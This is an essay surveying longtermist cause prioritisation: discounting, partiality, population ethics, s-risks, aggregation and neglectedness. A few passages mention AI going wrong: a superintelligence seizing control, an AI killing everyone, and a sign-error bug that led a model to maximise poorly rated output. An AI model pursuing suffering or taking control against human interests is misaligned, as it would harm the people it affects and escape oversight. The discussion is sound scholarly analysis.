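### What rate the experts choose

For a survey in 2014, Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 180 gave a rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose a rate between 0 and 0.1%. The median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest answer was 8%. These answers don't support the broad consensus on a rate at or near zero that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported.

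In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject. Of the 46 they identified, 29 replied, but only 14 gave a rate of pure time preference. Their median was 0.075%, much lower than the economists', but at that rate a life 10,000 years away still counts for only 1/1,800 as much as a present one.

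Some of the low positive answers may reflect the risk of catastrophe rather than a preference for earlier lives. One economist suggested a rate of about 0.2% for this reason, and one philosopher thought it reasonable to include existential risk in the rate.

The public's views are less clear. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by the psychologist Shane Frederick, in which 64% of people said that a death from pollution in a hundred years would be as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2%. Frederick warned that the question might lead people to think future lives should count for less, and that people might doubt whether the later lives would be saved.

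### Ties to family and contemporaries

Some philosophers defend discounting without claiming that future people matter less in themselves. Mogensen points out that you can care more about your wife than about strangers without thinking she has a higher moral status. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and our ties to later generations keep weakening. If people may be partial to their relatives, they may give less weight to each generation than to the one before. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

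The first of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to defend a standard discount rate was that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. You may be permitted to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but you would have a much stronger reason not to if that one person were your own child.

Parfit's second objection was that kinship gives our descendants extra weight, on top of what we owe to everyone. That extra weight disappears as the tie weakens, but a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this and uses it to test possible discount rates. At 1.5% a year, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now. We could accept that only if we also valued one of our own above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan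 loyalty.

Kinship also seems to give many donors no reason to favor present people. Someone in a rich country who is choosing between bednets and the far future usually has no family ties to the people who need the bednets. If anything, kinship favors future people, since some of them will be her descendants.

Mogensen answers that humanity can have reasons of partiality that no individual has. Suppose two mothers who don't know each other can together save two of three drowning people. The three are the first mother's son, the second mother's daughter, and a stranger to both women. Neither mother has any special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, everyone alive today might together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones, since all future people will be descendants of present humanity.

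On this view, there are no living strangers to compare our descendants with. But Mogensen notes that we could have discovered such strangers, humans living on another planet, and that the lack of them shouldn't change how much weight we give the future. The limit on discounting therefore remains. Mogensen suggests that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500, apart from any discount for the chance of extinction.

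Lloyd thinks that nearness in time matters in itself, not just as a sign of kinship. Suppose someone trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people five days from now, and the other 6,000 people seventy years from now. Many people Lloyd asked would stop the first, which fits any constant discount rate above about 0.26% a year.

To explain why nearness matters, Lloyd considers everything a person's actions could still affect. The person in the bunker shares nearly all of it with the people who would die in five days, so they have many of the same possible responsibilities. She shares less of it with people living seventy years from now, because the events of the intervening years will be over by then. At any given future time, however, she shares as much of it with people far away as with people nearby. Lloyd can therefore answer Kavka that we should treat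 distance in time differently from distance in space when deciding whom to save.

It isn't obvious why having the same possible responsibilities should create a tie as important as friendship. Lloyd regards the argument as shifting the burden of proof, not as a complete theory of special ties. The argument also applies only to beings who can have moral duties, so it gives no reason to discount the suffering of future animals, or of simulated minds that cannot make moral choices. It therefore does little to weaken the case for preventing many of the s-risks that worry Tomasik.

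Like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks the weight of future lives must level off above zero. Under such a rule, later generations can disagree with earlier ones about whom to save. If people today give equal weight to lives 500 and 600 years away, they would rather save two people in 600 years than one in 500. But people living 500 years from now may give the nearer life more than twice the weight of each later life, and would then save the one. Mogensen finds this acceptable because the two generations are different people with different loyalties, and disagreeing with someone else doesn't make a person inconsistent.

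Levelling off strongly affects the argument for priority. Suppose the donor gives every future life Mogensen's minimum weight of 1/500. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 spent on AI safety is then worth 0.2 present lives, eight times as much as $100 spent on bednets. On their main estimate of 10²⁴, the same $100 is worth two billion present lives. For bednets to be equally good, the weight would have to fall to 1 in 4,000 on the restricted estimate and 1 in 40 trillion on the main one.

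Lloyd reaches a different result by assuming that a future life costs $7 to save, based on the lowest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for preventing pandemics. A donor with $3,500 could then save one life now or 500 future lives, so a weight somewhat below 1/500 would favour bednets. Lloyd considers a weight that low reasonably plausible. Mogensen observes that, under common-sense morality, parents may buy luxuries for their own children even if this means valuing them hundreds or thousands of times as much as poor children abroad. But parents are only permitted, not required, to be this partial, and the donor has no comparable tie to the people her bednets would save.

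Partiality toward present people matters much more if humanity's future is short. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20% a century, spending $100 on AI safety saves 0.05 lives, four-fifths of them after this century. Giving those later lives a third of the weight of present ones is then enough to make bednets a better use of the money.

People's partiality might also make the future harder to influence. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, argue that longtermist values are unlikely to become permanent as long as people favour themselves and those close to them. If so, a fund that relies on later trustees to spend its money on the far future is less likely to succeed. This is a prediction about how people will behave, so it affects the probability of success but not how much future lives count. It also matters less for work such as asteroid detection, which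 doesn't need later generations to share the donor's values.

### How much the living must give up

If future people count equally, the living might have to make enormous sacrifices for them. Without pure time preference, a small benefit that lasts forever eventually outweighs any finite sacrifice. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, a benefit of one unit a year forever is worth only 100 units, so it cannot justify a larger sacrifice. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on certain assumptions and without pure time preference, people should save at least two-thirds of their income. He considered this an unacceptable strain on the present generation.

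Parfit replied that people who object to such sacrifices believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, not that future benefits matter less and less. They can say so directly by setting a limit. A limit also protects the living from excessive demands by the world's poor today, which a discount rate for time cannot do. Mogensen mentions other ways to reduce the sacrifice, such as a higher η. A higher η makes saving less attractive when later generations will be richer, because saving then takes from the poorer to give to the richer.

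Many moral theories set a limit of this kind. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves describes agent-centred prerogatives, which permit people to give some priority to themselves and those close to them. They would let you buy your child an expensive gift even if a charity would do more good with the money. Someone could therefore accept that future people count equally and still deny that anyone has to put them first.

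Greaves and MacAskill answer with their stakes-sensitivity argument. Its first premise, the principle behind the drowning-child case, is that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is comparatively small and the choice violates no serious moral constraint. The second premise is that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

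It follows that in those decisions people ought to choose a near-best option and, if strong longtermism is true, one that does much more good in the far future than in the near future. To support the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill note that people lose many of their usual prerogatives in wartime, including the freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and avoid serious danger. The premise still allows some prerogatives to hold whatever the stakes, such as saving your own child, and some acts to be always wrong, such as torture.

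The second premise is most plausible for a donor who has already decided how much to give. Sending $10,000 to AI safety costs her no more than sending it to bednets, so her prerogative to look after herself is no reason to prefer bednets. It is less clear how much she should give in total, or how much a society should spend. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is an absolute limit on required sacrifice, society and most people in rich countries are far below it.

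Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think small benefits to very many individuals cannot add up to a duty. The donor's gift to AI safety improves each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 10 billion, while bednets lower some children's risk of death by far more. Greaves and MacAskill object that this reasoning would also excuse a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, or a citizen from ever voting, since one person's contribution barely affects anyone else's chances. But they acknowledge a referee's reply that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. A donor who knows a village where children are dying of malaria could therefore accept that the stakes are high in wartime and elections and still think she owes those children the bednets.

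## Beings who may never exist, and whether extinction or suffering is the greater risk

Someone can give future people the same weight as present people and still think nothing is lost if they never exist. Most of the lives in the longtermist calculation belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives, so the donor needs a view about whether it is good to bring them into existence. This question belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people.

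### The non-identity problem

The non-identity problem makes it hard to accept the intuitive view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies it to climate policy. Suppose a government can either cut emissions sharply or keep burning coal. Each policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, so after two centuries almost nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Someone born in 2250 into a hot, poor world can't complain that the coal made her worse off, because without it she would never have lived, and her life is still worth living. Burning coal seems to be bad for nobody born that late, yet most people think it wrongs future generations.

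One solution is to compare how well people's lives go under each policy, whoever those people are. But an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that some theories that do this lead to another problem, the repugnant conclusion described below.

Greaves and MacAskill use climate change to argue against the view that we owe nothing to people whose existence depends on our choices. On that view, governments would have no duty to protect future people from climate change. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that creating additional people is good, because the climate case compares two populations, one under each policy, whereas extinction would leave no future population to compare.

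### What each view implies about extinction

On the total view, extinction is a disaster mainly because of the happy lives it prevents. But this view also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher.

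Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that humanity may already face a comparison like this. The number of land vertebrates has fallen by an average of 28% in forty years, largely because of people. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, and far more of them would live without us, the total view might favour human extinction. But if most of their lives are worse than nothing, the decline is a reason to favour human survival. Our descendants might also be the only ones able to protect life on Earth when the Sun becomes too bright for it, in about a billion years.

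One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 10, a future with 10¹⁴ people at a welfare of 12 adds 2 × 10¹⁴ to the value of the world, and the same number of people at a welfare of 8 subtracts the same amount. On this view, extinction counts as a loss only if humanity's future would be fairly good, not just better than nothing.

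Under a person-affecting view, a painless extinction is bad only for the people who die in it. A donor with this view can still prefer AI safety to bednets if she thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 1%, but the number of people who might live in the future gives her no extra reason to do so.

The asymmetry is the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. It fits the common belief that couples should avoid having a child who would suffer terribly, but have no duty to have a happy one. Nils Holtug and others have argued that the asymmetry favours extinction, because any large future will include some miserable people, and adding happy people does nothing to offset their suffering.

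Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow. The table gives the welfare of three people in three possible worlds:

| World | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World C is plausibly better than World B, because the same people exist in both and Cleo gains more than Ben loses. According to the asymmetry, World A is not better than B, since B only adds lives worth living to A. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A is not better than C, even though C adds Ben's miserable life. Adding a happy life can therefore offset the badness of adding a miserable one, even if adding the happy life alone would not make the world better.

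Added lives can cancel out good things too. Suppose that in one world Ada lives alone with a welfare of 5. In a second world, Ada is at 6 and Ben also exists, at 1. In a third, both are at 5. The third world is better than the second because it has more welfare, equally shared. But according to the asymmetry, the third is no better than the first, because it only adds Ben. So the second is no better than the first either, even though Ada is better off in it. This is a problem for people who accept the asymmetry but want to save humanity for another reason, such as the value of preserving something that already exists. The added lives may cancel out that value and leave extinction no worse than survival.

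Suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering. On the strictest of them, negative utilitarianism, an outcome with less suffering is always better, however much happiness the other contains. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view would require anyone with a weapon that could kill all people instantly and painlessly to use it. Mogensen replies that animals would go on suffering, so negative utilitarianism clearly favours only the extinction of every being that can suffer. Few philosophers now take the strict view seriously.

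Mogensen (2022) argues in *The weight of suffering* that milder assumptions can still imply that no amount of happiness can outweigh a million lives of agony. The first assumption is that no number of lives only slightly worse than nothing could be worse than those million lives. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any population of happy people. The argument also needs a few further assumptions about how to combine populations.

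Someone could deny that slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. In his later paper, Mogensen describes a version of the total view that denies this by treating some goods, such as autonomy and scientific understanding, as more valuable than any amount of simple pleasure. The best human lives could then outweigh any number of slightly bad lives, perhaps including those of chickens on intensive farms. This version also avoids the repugnant conclusion.

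### Bad futures with a large population

These views agree much more about a future in which an enormous population will exist whatever we do. Suppose there will be 10¹⁴ people, with an average welfare of either 50 or −50. Making the better future more likely raises expected average welfare without changing how many people exist.

| View | Painless extinction instead of a happy future | A miserable future instead of an equally large happy one |
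|---|---|---|
| Total view | Far worse | Far worse |
| Person-affecting, matching different people across outcomes | Bad only for people alive today | Far worse |
| Person-affecting, comparing only the same people | Bad only for people alive today | No verdict on people who exist in only one future |
| Asymmetry | Bad only for people alive today | Far worse |
| Negative utilitarianism | Better, if it ends all suffering | Far worse |

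Greaves and MacAskill consider views that compare only the same people implausible for this reason. They use the wider agreement to defend their argument about AI. If civilisation will be large whether or not a superintelligence or a dictator takes control of it, work on AI safety would improve a future that would be populated anyway. That would be worth doing even if this future looked bad overall, because it would make civilisation less miserable.

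This defence works only if the future population consists of beings whose lives can go well or badly. If an AI killed everyone and ran its factories with machines that felt nothing, the result would be like extinction, and the views would conflict again. The defence is stronger in the case of the dictator, who might want human followers.

It is also uncertain whether making AI do what people want would prevent great suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* warns that this work could give a cruel ruler control of a powerful tool. The work could also come close to succeeding, which might be worse than failing completely. An AI that is indifferent to suffering has no reason to cause it for its own sake, but a small error might make an AI trained to care about suffering pursue it instead. A similar but harmless error occurred at OpenAI, where a bug led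 a language model to produce as much as possible of the kind of output that people had rated poorly.

### Whether digital minds would count

In Greaves and MacAskill's table, including digital minds raises the number of future lives on Earth from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. Digital minds would also make it easier to settle space, since a computer needs less to survive a long journey than a human body does. A future with digital minds could hold far more happiness or far more suffering than one without them.

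Greaves and MacAskill argue that digital minds would plausibly matter as much as people do. They say the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the view that consciousness doesn't have to be biological. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more cautious. It says that digital minds might be able to suffer according to some theories, depending on how they are built, but that the issue is controversial.

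Even if we knew which machines were conscious, we would still have to decide which machines mattered morally. Mogensen sets out several views. Many philosophers think a being matters if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Others think any conscious experience might be enough, or that preferences might be enough without any experience. On that last view, an AI with goals of its own could have interests even if it felt nothing. Philosophers also disagree about whether equal pains always count equally, or count for less in beings with a lower moral status.

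Someone who doubts that digital minds could matter may still have to include them in an expected value calculation. A 1% credence that 10¹⁸ of them will live and count equally adds 10¹⁶ to the expected number of lives, a hundred times the figure for biological humans on Earth. To leave them out, a person would need either a credence below about one in 10,000 or a rule that ignores small probabilities.

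Their lives might also be unlike any known today. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy of minds copied from human brains, many made for a single task and lasting only minutes or hours. If a new life improves the world only when its welfare is well above zero, a vast number of these short lives could make the world worse even if they were all pleasant.

### The case for putting s-risks first

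*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) says the case for this focus depends on three claims: that we should focus on the long-term future, that reducing suffering deserves priority, and that the best way to reduce it is to prevent the very worst outcomes. Someone who thinks happiness and suffering are equally important could still accept the second claim, because they expect the future to go badly or think suffering is easier to prevent than happiness is to create.

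S-risks could arise in several ways. A civilisation might use suffering digital minds as workers, or run detailed simulations of evolution that contain suffering animals. Rulers might torture people out of cruelty or to punish them. AIs with different goals might threaten to cause suffering to win a conflict, and carry out the threat if the other side refused. Wild animals might suffer on many other planets, whether or not people put them there.

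Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each disaster scenario is unlikely, at least one may be fairly likely to happen. With ten independent scenarios, each with a 1% probability, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. They cite evidence that people underestimate probabilities of this kind. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, showing that digital minds are impossible would not rule out astronomical suffering from animal farming or tyranny.

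But the routes may not be independent. If all ten require space settlement, and settlement has only a 2% chance, the total probability can't be more than 2%. Baumann notes that some scenarios don't need space settlement, because even an Earthbound future could contain vast numbers of beings who can suffer. For a long list of scenarios to show that the total is high, we still need some reason to think that each one has more than a negligible probability.

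Three possible futures illustrate the argument for concentrating on the worst cases: one without suffering (50% likely), one with about as much as today, or 1 unit (49%), and one with a million units (1%). The worst future contributes 10,000 units to the expected total, and the middle one contributes 0.49. Lowering the chance of the worst future from 1% to 0.99% reduces expected suffering by 100 units, about 200 times as much as removing all the suffering from the middle one. But if the worst future has only a one-in-10-million chance, it contributes 0.1 units and the middle future matters more.

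Baumann admits that taking expected value seriously can be hard to distinguish from reasoning like the victim of Pascal's Mugging. Baumann considers it unclear how much of the expected suffering is in the worst cases, and supports a moderate rather than exclusive focus on them.

Althaus and Gloor add that disasters may be easier to avoid than utopias are to create, because a utopia requires many things to go right at once. They also think people don't like to contemplate s-risks, so few people work on them. Baumann agrees that wishful thinking might lead people to dismiss these risks but notes that people can be biased towards pessimism too.

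### The exchange-rate test

Althaus and Gloor compare lowering the risk of extinction to buying lottery tickets for all possible futures, good and bad. Whether the tickets are worth having depends on an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Preserving the future is good only if

expected happiness ÷ expected suffering > happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering.

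*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* defines the N-ratio as the amount of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering, and the E-ratio as expected suffering divided by expected happiness. The future's expected happiness outweighs its expected suffering when the product of the two ratios is less than one.

Suppose there are three possible futures if humanity survives:

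| Future | Probability | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 80% | 25 | 5 |
| Terrible | 10% | 0 | 260 |

The expected happiness is 100 + 20 = 120 units and the expected suffering is 4 + 26 = 30 units, a ratio of 4 to 1. Survival is therefore worth having if three units of happiness make up for one of suffering, but not if five are needed. The next table compares the value of raising the chance of survival by one percentage point with the value of turning a terrible future into an ordinary one with the same probability.

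| Happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering | One point more chance of survival | One point moved from terrible to ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 13 |

Preventing terrible futures does more good in every row, even when happiness and suffering count equally. But this result depends on how much happiness the excellent future holds. If it held a million units instead of a thousand, the ratio would be about 3,300, and one more point of survival would be worth about 1,000 units in every row.

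The result also depends on attitudes to risk. Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion strengthens their case, because a risk-averse person should be keener to prevent catastrophes. This is true if extinction is the worst possible outcome. If a worse one is possible, a risk-averse person might prefer extinction, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued.

Pettigrew uses a rule of Lara Buchak's that starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the chance, and happiness and suffering count equally. The three futures are then worth 1,000, 20 and −260, with chances of 10%, 80% and 10%. The calculation starts at −260, adds 280 × 0.9² for the step up to 20, and adds 980 × 0.1² for the step up to 1,000. The total is about −23, although the expected value is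 90. Someone who followed this rule would choose a painless extinction, with a value of zero, over survival.

Buchak argues for a rule that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should be about as cautious as anyone reasonably could be. Mogensen objects that her argument can't justify applying this rule to the whole future, because we would have to work out how good each option is for each person, given their attitude to risk, and that is undefined for someone who might never exist. People may still choose to be cautious about how well the world goes, but Buchak's argument doesn't show that they must.

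### How people weigh happiness against suffering

Philosophers disagree about how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering, but surveys offer some evidence of what other people think. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked some Americans to imagine a world where each of 1,000 people felt either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured. On average, they thought about 76% of the people had to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. Others, who were asked how much of each person's life had to be happy, gave almost the same answer. Both answers imply a ratio of happiness to suffering of about three to one.

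But torture may be more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment, the researchers used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. People still wanted 72% of the population to be happy when everyone was at one extreme or the other. They wanted 65% when everyone was only mildly happy or mildly unhappy, so the ratio of happy to unhappy people fell from about 2.6 to 1.8.

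Other answers from the same experiment suggest that people weren't adding up welfare. When the happy people were at +1 and the unhappy ones at −100, people said on average that 82% happy was enough, although a hundred people in those proportions have a total welfare of 82 − 1,800 = −1,718. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy ones at −1, just over 1% happy would give a positive total, but people wanted 62%. The survey is therefore better evidence that people give suffering extra weight than of how much.

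It does count against the idea that most people are neutral about creating happy lives. Participants in Caviola and colleagues' other experiments thought it good to add a happy person to the world and bad to add an unhappy one. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, nearly 75% of respondents thought a possible child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to whether a couple should have the child, while only 15% thought just the suffering was relevant.

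The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites Caviola and colleagues' results to support that priority. If it takes three units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering, preventing terrible futures does become more urgent, but this counts against preserving humanity only if expected happiness is less than three times expected suffering. The participants' answers may also be a poor guide to the truth. Some participants preferred adding suffering people to an even more miserable world because it raised average happiness, and the preference for the world with the better total grew stronger when the researchers encouraged people to reflect.

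### Objections to putting s-risks first

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that only the scale of s-risks is new, in reply to the many people who think they are too speculative to take seriously. Cruelty, indifference and natural selection have already caused immense suffering through war, factory farming and life in the wild, and new technology could spread the same causes much further. These precedents make some future suffering believable, but we can't tell from them how likely suffering on a cosmic scale is.

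The same causes might create unexpected happiness. An indifferent superintelligence could run happy simulations as easily as miserable ones. Althaus and Gloor accept this but give two reasons to expect the harm to outweigh the benefit. First, someone who gives suffering even slightly more weight than happiness would consider an equal mixture bad. Second, they think that what people value is more specific than what they want to avoid, so a process aimed at neither is more likely to produce something bad by accident. For example, few people would care much about a mind that existed for only a few happy seconds. This second argument is less convincing to someone who thinks every moment of pleasure is good.

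A more serious objection is that most of the future's expected value may be in its best outcomes. If equally extreme happiness and suffering count equally, Althaus and Gloor themselves expect more happiness than suffering, and plausibly much more. They think most of the happiness is in a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it. In the example above, lowering the chance of the excellent future from 10% to 1%, and making an ordinary future more likely instead, reduces the ratio from 4 to about 1.06.

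Some effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor consider this overconfident, given how little anyone knows about the future and how much suffering the past contains. Suppose you give 99% credence to a future with that ratio and 1% to a future of the same size that is half happiness and half suffering. Expected happiness is then only about 200 times expected suffering. This is a good argument against extreme optimism, but a future with that ratio still passes the test unless it takes about 200 units of happiness to offset one unit of suffering.

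Baumann points out that if a vast number of people will make their own decisions in the future, each person today may have only a tiny share of the influence over what happens, which could exactly cancel out the size of the stakes. However, people today can affect all later generations, who can't affect them in return, so the present may be an unusually influential time.

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, and that few intelligent beings would want to increase suffering. It may therefore be harder to lower the probability of a terrible future by one percentage point than to raise the probability of survival by the same amount. Someone who believes this must assume a larger exchange rate, or a much worse terrible future, to reach the table's conclusion.

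Someone unsure about all these views might want humanity to survive so that later generations can work out which is right. But the guide argues that s-risks are most likely in futures where people who would think carefully about morality have lost control, so nobody could correct the mistake even if humanity survived.

People who worry about suffering need not oppose human survival. Althaus and Gloor recommend cooperating with people who want humanity to have a long future, by trying to make that future less dangerous. Making the world more stable, for example, serves both aims, but they think a shelter that helps people rebuild after a catastrophe might not, because the rebuilt civilisation could have worse values and more dangerous arms races.

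### Many small benefits against a few large ones

All of these calculations add up benefits across different people. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) argues that strong longtermism depends on this more than its defenders acknowledge. If you can either save one person from death or cure any number of headaches, many people think you should save the person. On a non-aggregative view, smaller claims never add up against a larger one. On a partially aggregative view, they can if they are similar enough, so ten people facing severe disability could outweigh one facing death, but a billion people with headaches could not.

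Heikkinen imagines a donor named Lisa who has $1 million for medical treatment. She can save one life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over hundreds of years. Both kinds of view tell her to save the life, while strong longtermism appears to favour the foundation. Human survival may be like the foundation because, even if existence benefits people, Heikkinen thinks it plausibly benefits each of them less than escaping extreme poverty would.

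The philosopher Johann Frick used a case like the following to argue that we should judge the strength of people's claims by their chances before the outcome is known. Suppose a million children will all die without a vaccine, and everyone has to receive the same one. One vaccine gives every child a 99% chance of survival. The other saves everyone except 10,000 known children with a particular gene, whom it kills. Each vaccine leads to about 10,000 deaths, but the first seems better because no child faces more than a 1% risk. If Frick is right, a tiny chance of a great benefit gives someone only a weak claim, and the donor's gift to AI safety offers each person only a tiny chance.

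Greaves and MacAskill reply that ignoring tiny benefits would also excuse people from voting or from fighting in the Second World War. Heikkinen answers that this objection applies only to someone who ignores small benefits altogether. A partially aggregative view can require you to vote when it is little trouble, but forbid you to vote if doing so meant leaving someone to die.

Heikkinen's objection has limits too, because if identified people always came first, we would have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one identified person. Heikkinen therefore follows Frick in also giving some weight to totals, and assumes that the longtermist option isn't overwhelmingly better in expectation. But on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety is thousands or even trillions of times better than bednets. Anyone who accepts those figures and gives any weight to totals needs a further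 reason not to put AI safety first.

Heikkinen suggests that a partially aggregative longtermist might give more attention to s-risks. Future agony is at least as serious as most harms people suffer today, so claims to avoid it could be added together. But each possible victim has only a tiny chance of benefiting from the donor's actions, and Heikkinen acknowledges that a view based on individual chances might dismiss those claims as well.

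## What neglectedness adds to the argument

A donor who accepts that the stakes are vast still needs to know how much her money would help, because even an enormous problem is a poor choice if an extra dollar does nothing to solve it. Effective altruists usually compare problems by importance, tractability (how easy it is to make progress) and neglectedness. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created this framework, and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours turned it into a formula.

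### Three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each factor as a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When you multiply the three together, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar.

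Suppose two problems are equally important and equally tractable. Solving 1% of either would save 1,000 lives, and a 10% increase in either field's resources would solve another 1% of its problem. One field receives $10 million a year and the other $10 billion. An extra $1 million increases the first field's resources by 10% and saves 1,000 lives. It increases the second field's resources by only 0.01% and saves one life, because that field already receives 1,000 times as much money.

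80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points represent a tenfold difference. A problem that receives $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness and one that receives $10 billion a year scores 2, so the six-point gap represents a 1,000-fold difference in spending.

### Why the next dollar does less

The example assumes that a 10% increase solves the same share of the problem whether the field is small or large. This is true if progress grows with the logarithm of resources. If a field has received R dollars and has solved a share P of its problem, then

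P = a + k ln R,

where a and k are constants. The next dollar solves a further share of k/R, the slope of this curve. If solving the whole problem is worth I, the next dollar is worth I × k/R. For problems with the same I and k, its value is therefore proportional to one over what people have already spent.

Cotton-Barratt (2014) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that many fields have roughly logarithmic returns. Suppose a field contains ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. The first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion, so each batch costs ten times as much as the one before. The pattern holds only if difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten and harder problems are not systematically more valuable.

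Some evidence supports the rule. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug development has grown exponentially. This fits the rule, though there may be other reasons for it. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start and end of a field. He cites a study that measured progress by counting leading contributors and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones. With square-root growth, the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to the square root of past spending, so the smaller field in the example would be only about 32 times better, not 1,000 times.

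### How this affects the expected value

In the product d × V, neglectedness affects only d, the amount by which a gift shifts the probability of catastrophe. V stays the same, because the number of future lives lost to extinction doesn't depend on how many people tried to prevent it.

A donor with no direct estimate of d can treat low spending as a reason to expect a larger d. If she already has an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve, she shouldn't increase it for neglectedness. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of AI safety spending would prevent 1% of catastrophes. That figure should already reflect how much of the easy work remains, so raising it because the field is small would count the same fact twice. 80,000 Hours warns that people who use the framework informally can make this kind of mistake.

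Past spending can still help her apply an estimate to a gift of a different size. If a field has received $100 million so far and returns are logarithmic, the first dollar of the next $1 billion does about four times as much good as the average dollar and 11 times as much as the last.

Asteroid detection, for example, has used up its best opportunities. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the Spaceguard Survey saved 500 million lives per $100, about 1,700 times as many as the 300,000 that further detection would save. The difference is this large because the survey left only about a hundredth of the original risk, and finding the remaining large asteroids would cost about 17 times as much as the survey did.

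This drop in effectiveness per dollar is much steeper than the logarithmic rule predicts. If the field had started with $1 million, each second-stage dollar would be only about 25 times less effective than each first-stage dollar under the rule. The difference fits Cotton-Barratt's warning about the end of a field. Low past spending is therefore a poor guide to the value of further spending when a field's work is nearly finished. The $71 million total is small compared with spending on most global problems, yet it bought nearly all the reduction in risk that detection could offer.

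### Thresholds and set-up costs

Work on some problems does almost no good until the problem is fully solved. *Against neglectedness* lists eradicating a disease, developing a vaccine, and making advanced AI safe, if even a small flaw could lead to disaster. If the solution needs a fixed amount of work, the first hour is worth the same as the last.

One reply is that people rarely know how much work a solution needs. Suppose a problem will take between $1 million and $10 billion to solve, and each tenfold range is equally likely. If $10 million hasn't solved it, three of the four ranges remain, and another $10 million has about a 10% chance of solving it. If $1 billion hasn't solved it, only one range remains, and another $1 billion has a 30% chance. Each dollar is still about 33 times less likely to solve the problem in the second case. Kwa (2022) uses this kind of uncertainty in *Most problems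 fall within a 100x tractability range* to explain why returns might be logarithmic even when a problem has a threshold.

The reply fails when people know roughly where the threshold is. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that nobody had spent anything on a COVID-19 vaccine when the disease appeared, but that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million obviously wouldn't have paid for developing one and distributing it to billions of people. Small early grants can still be valuable if they attract later funding, though much more money for the vaccine was certain to come anyway.

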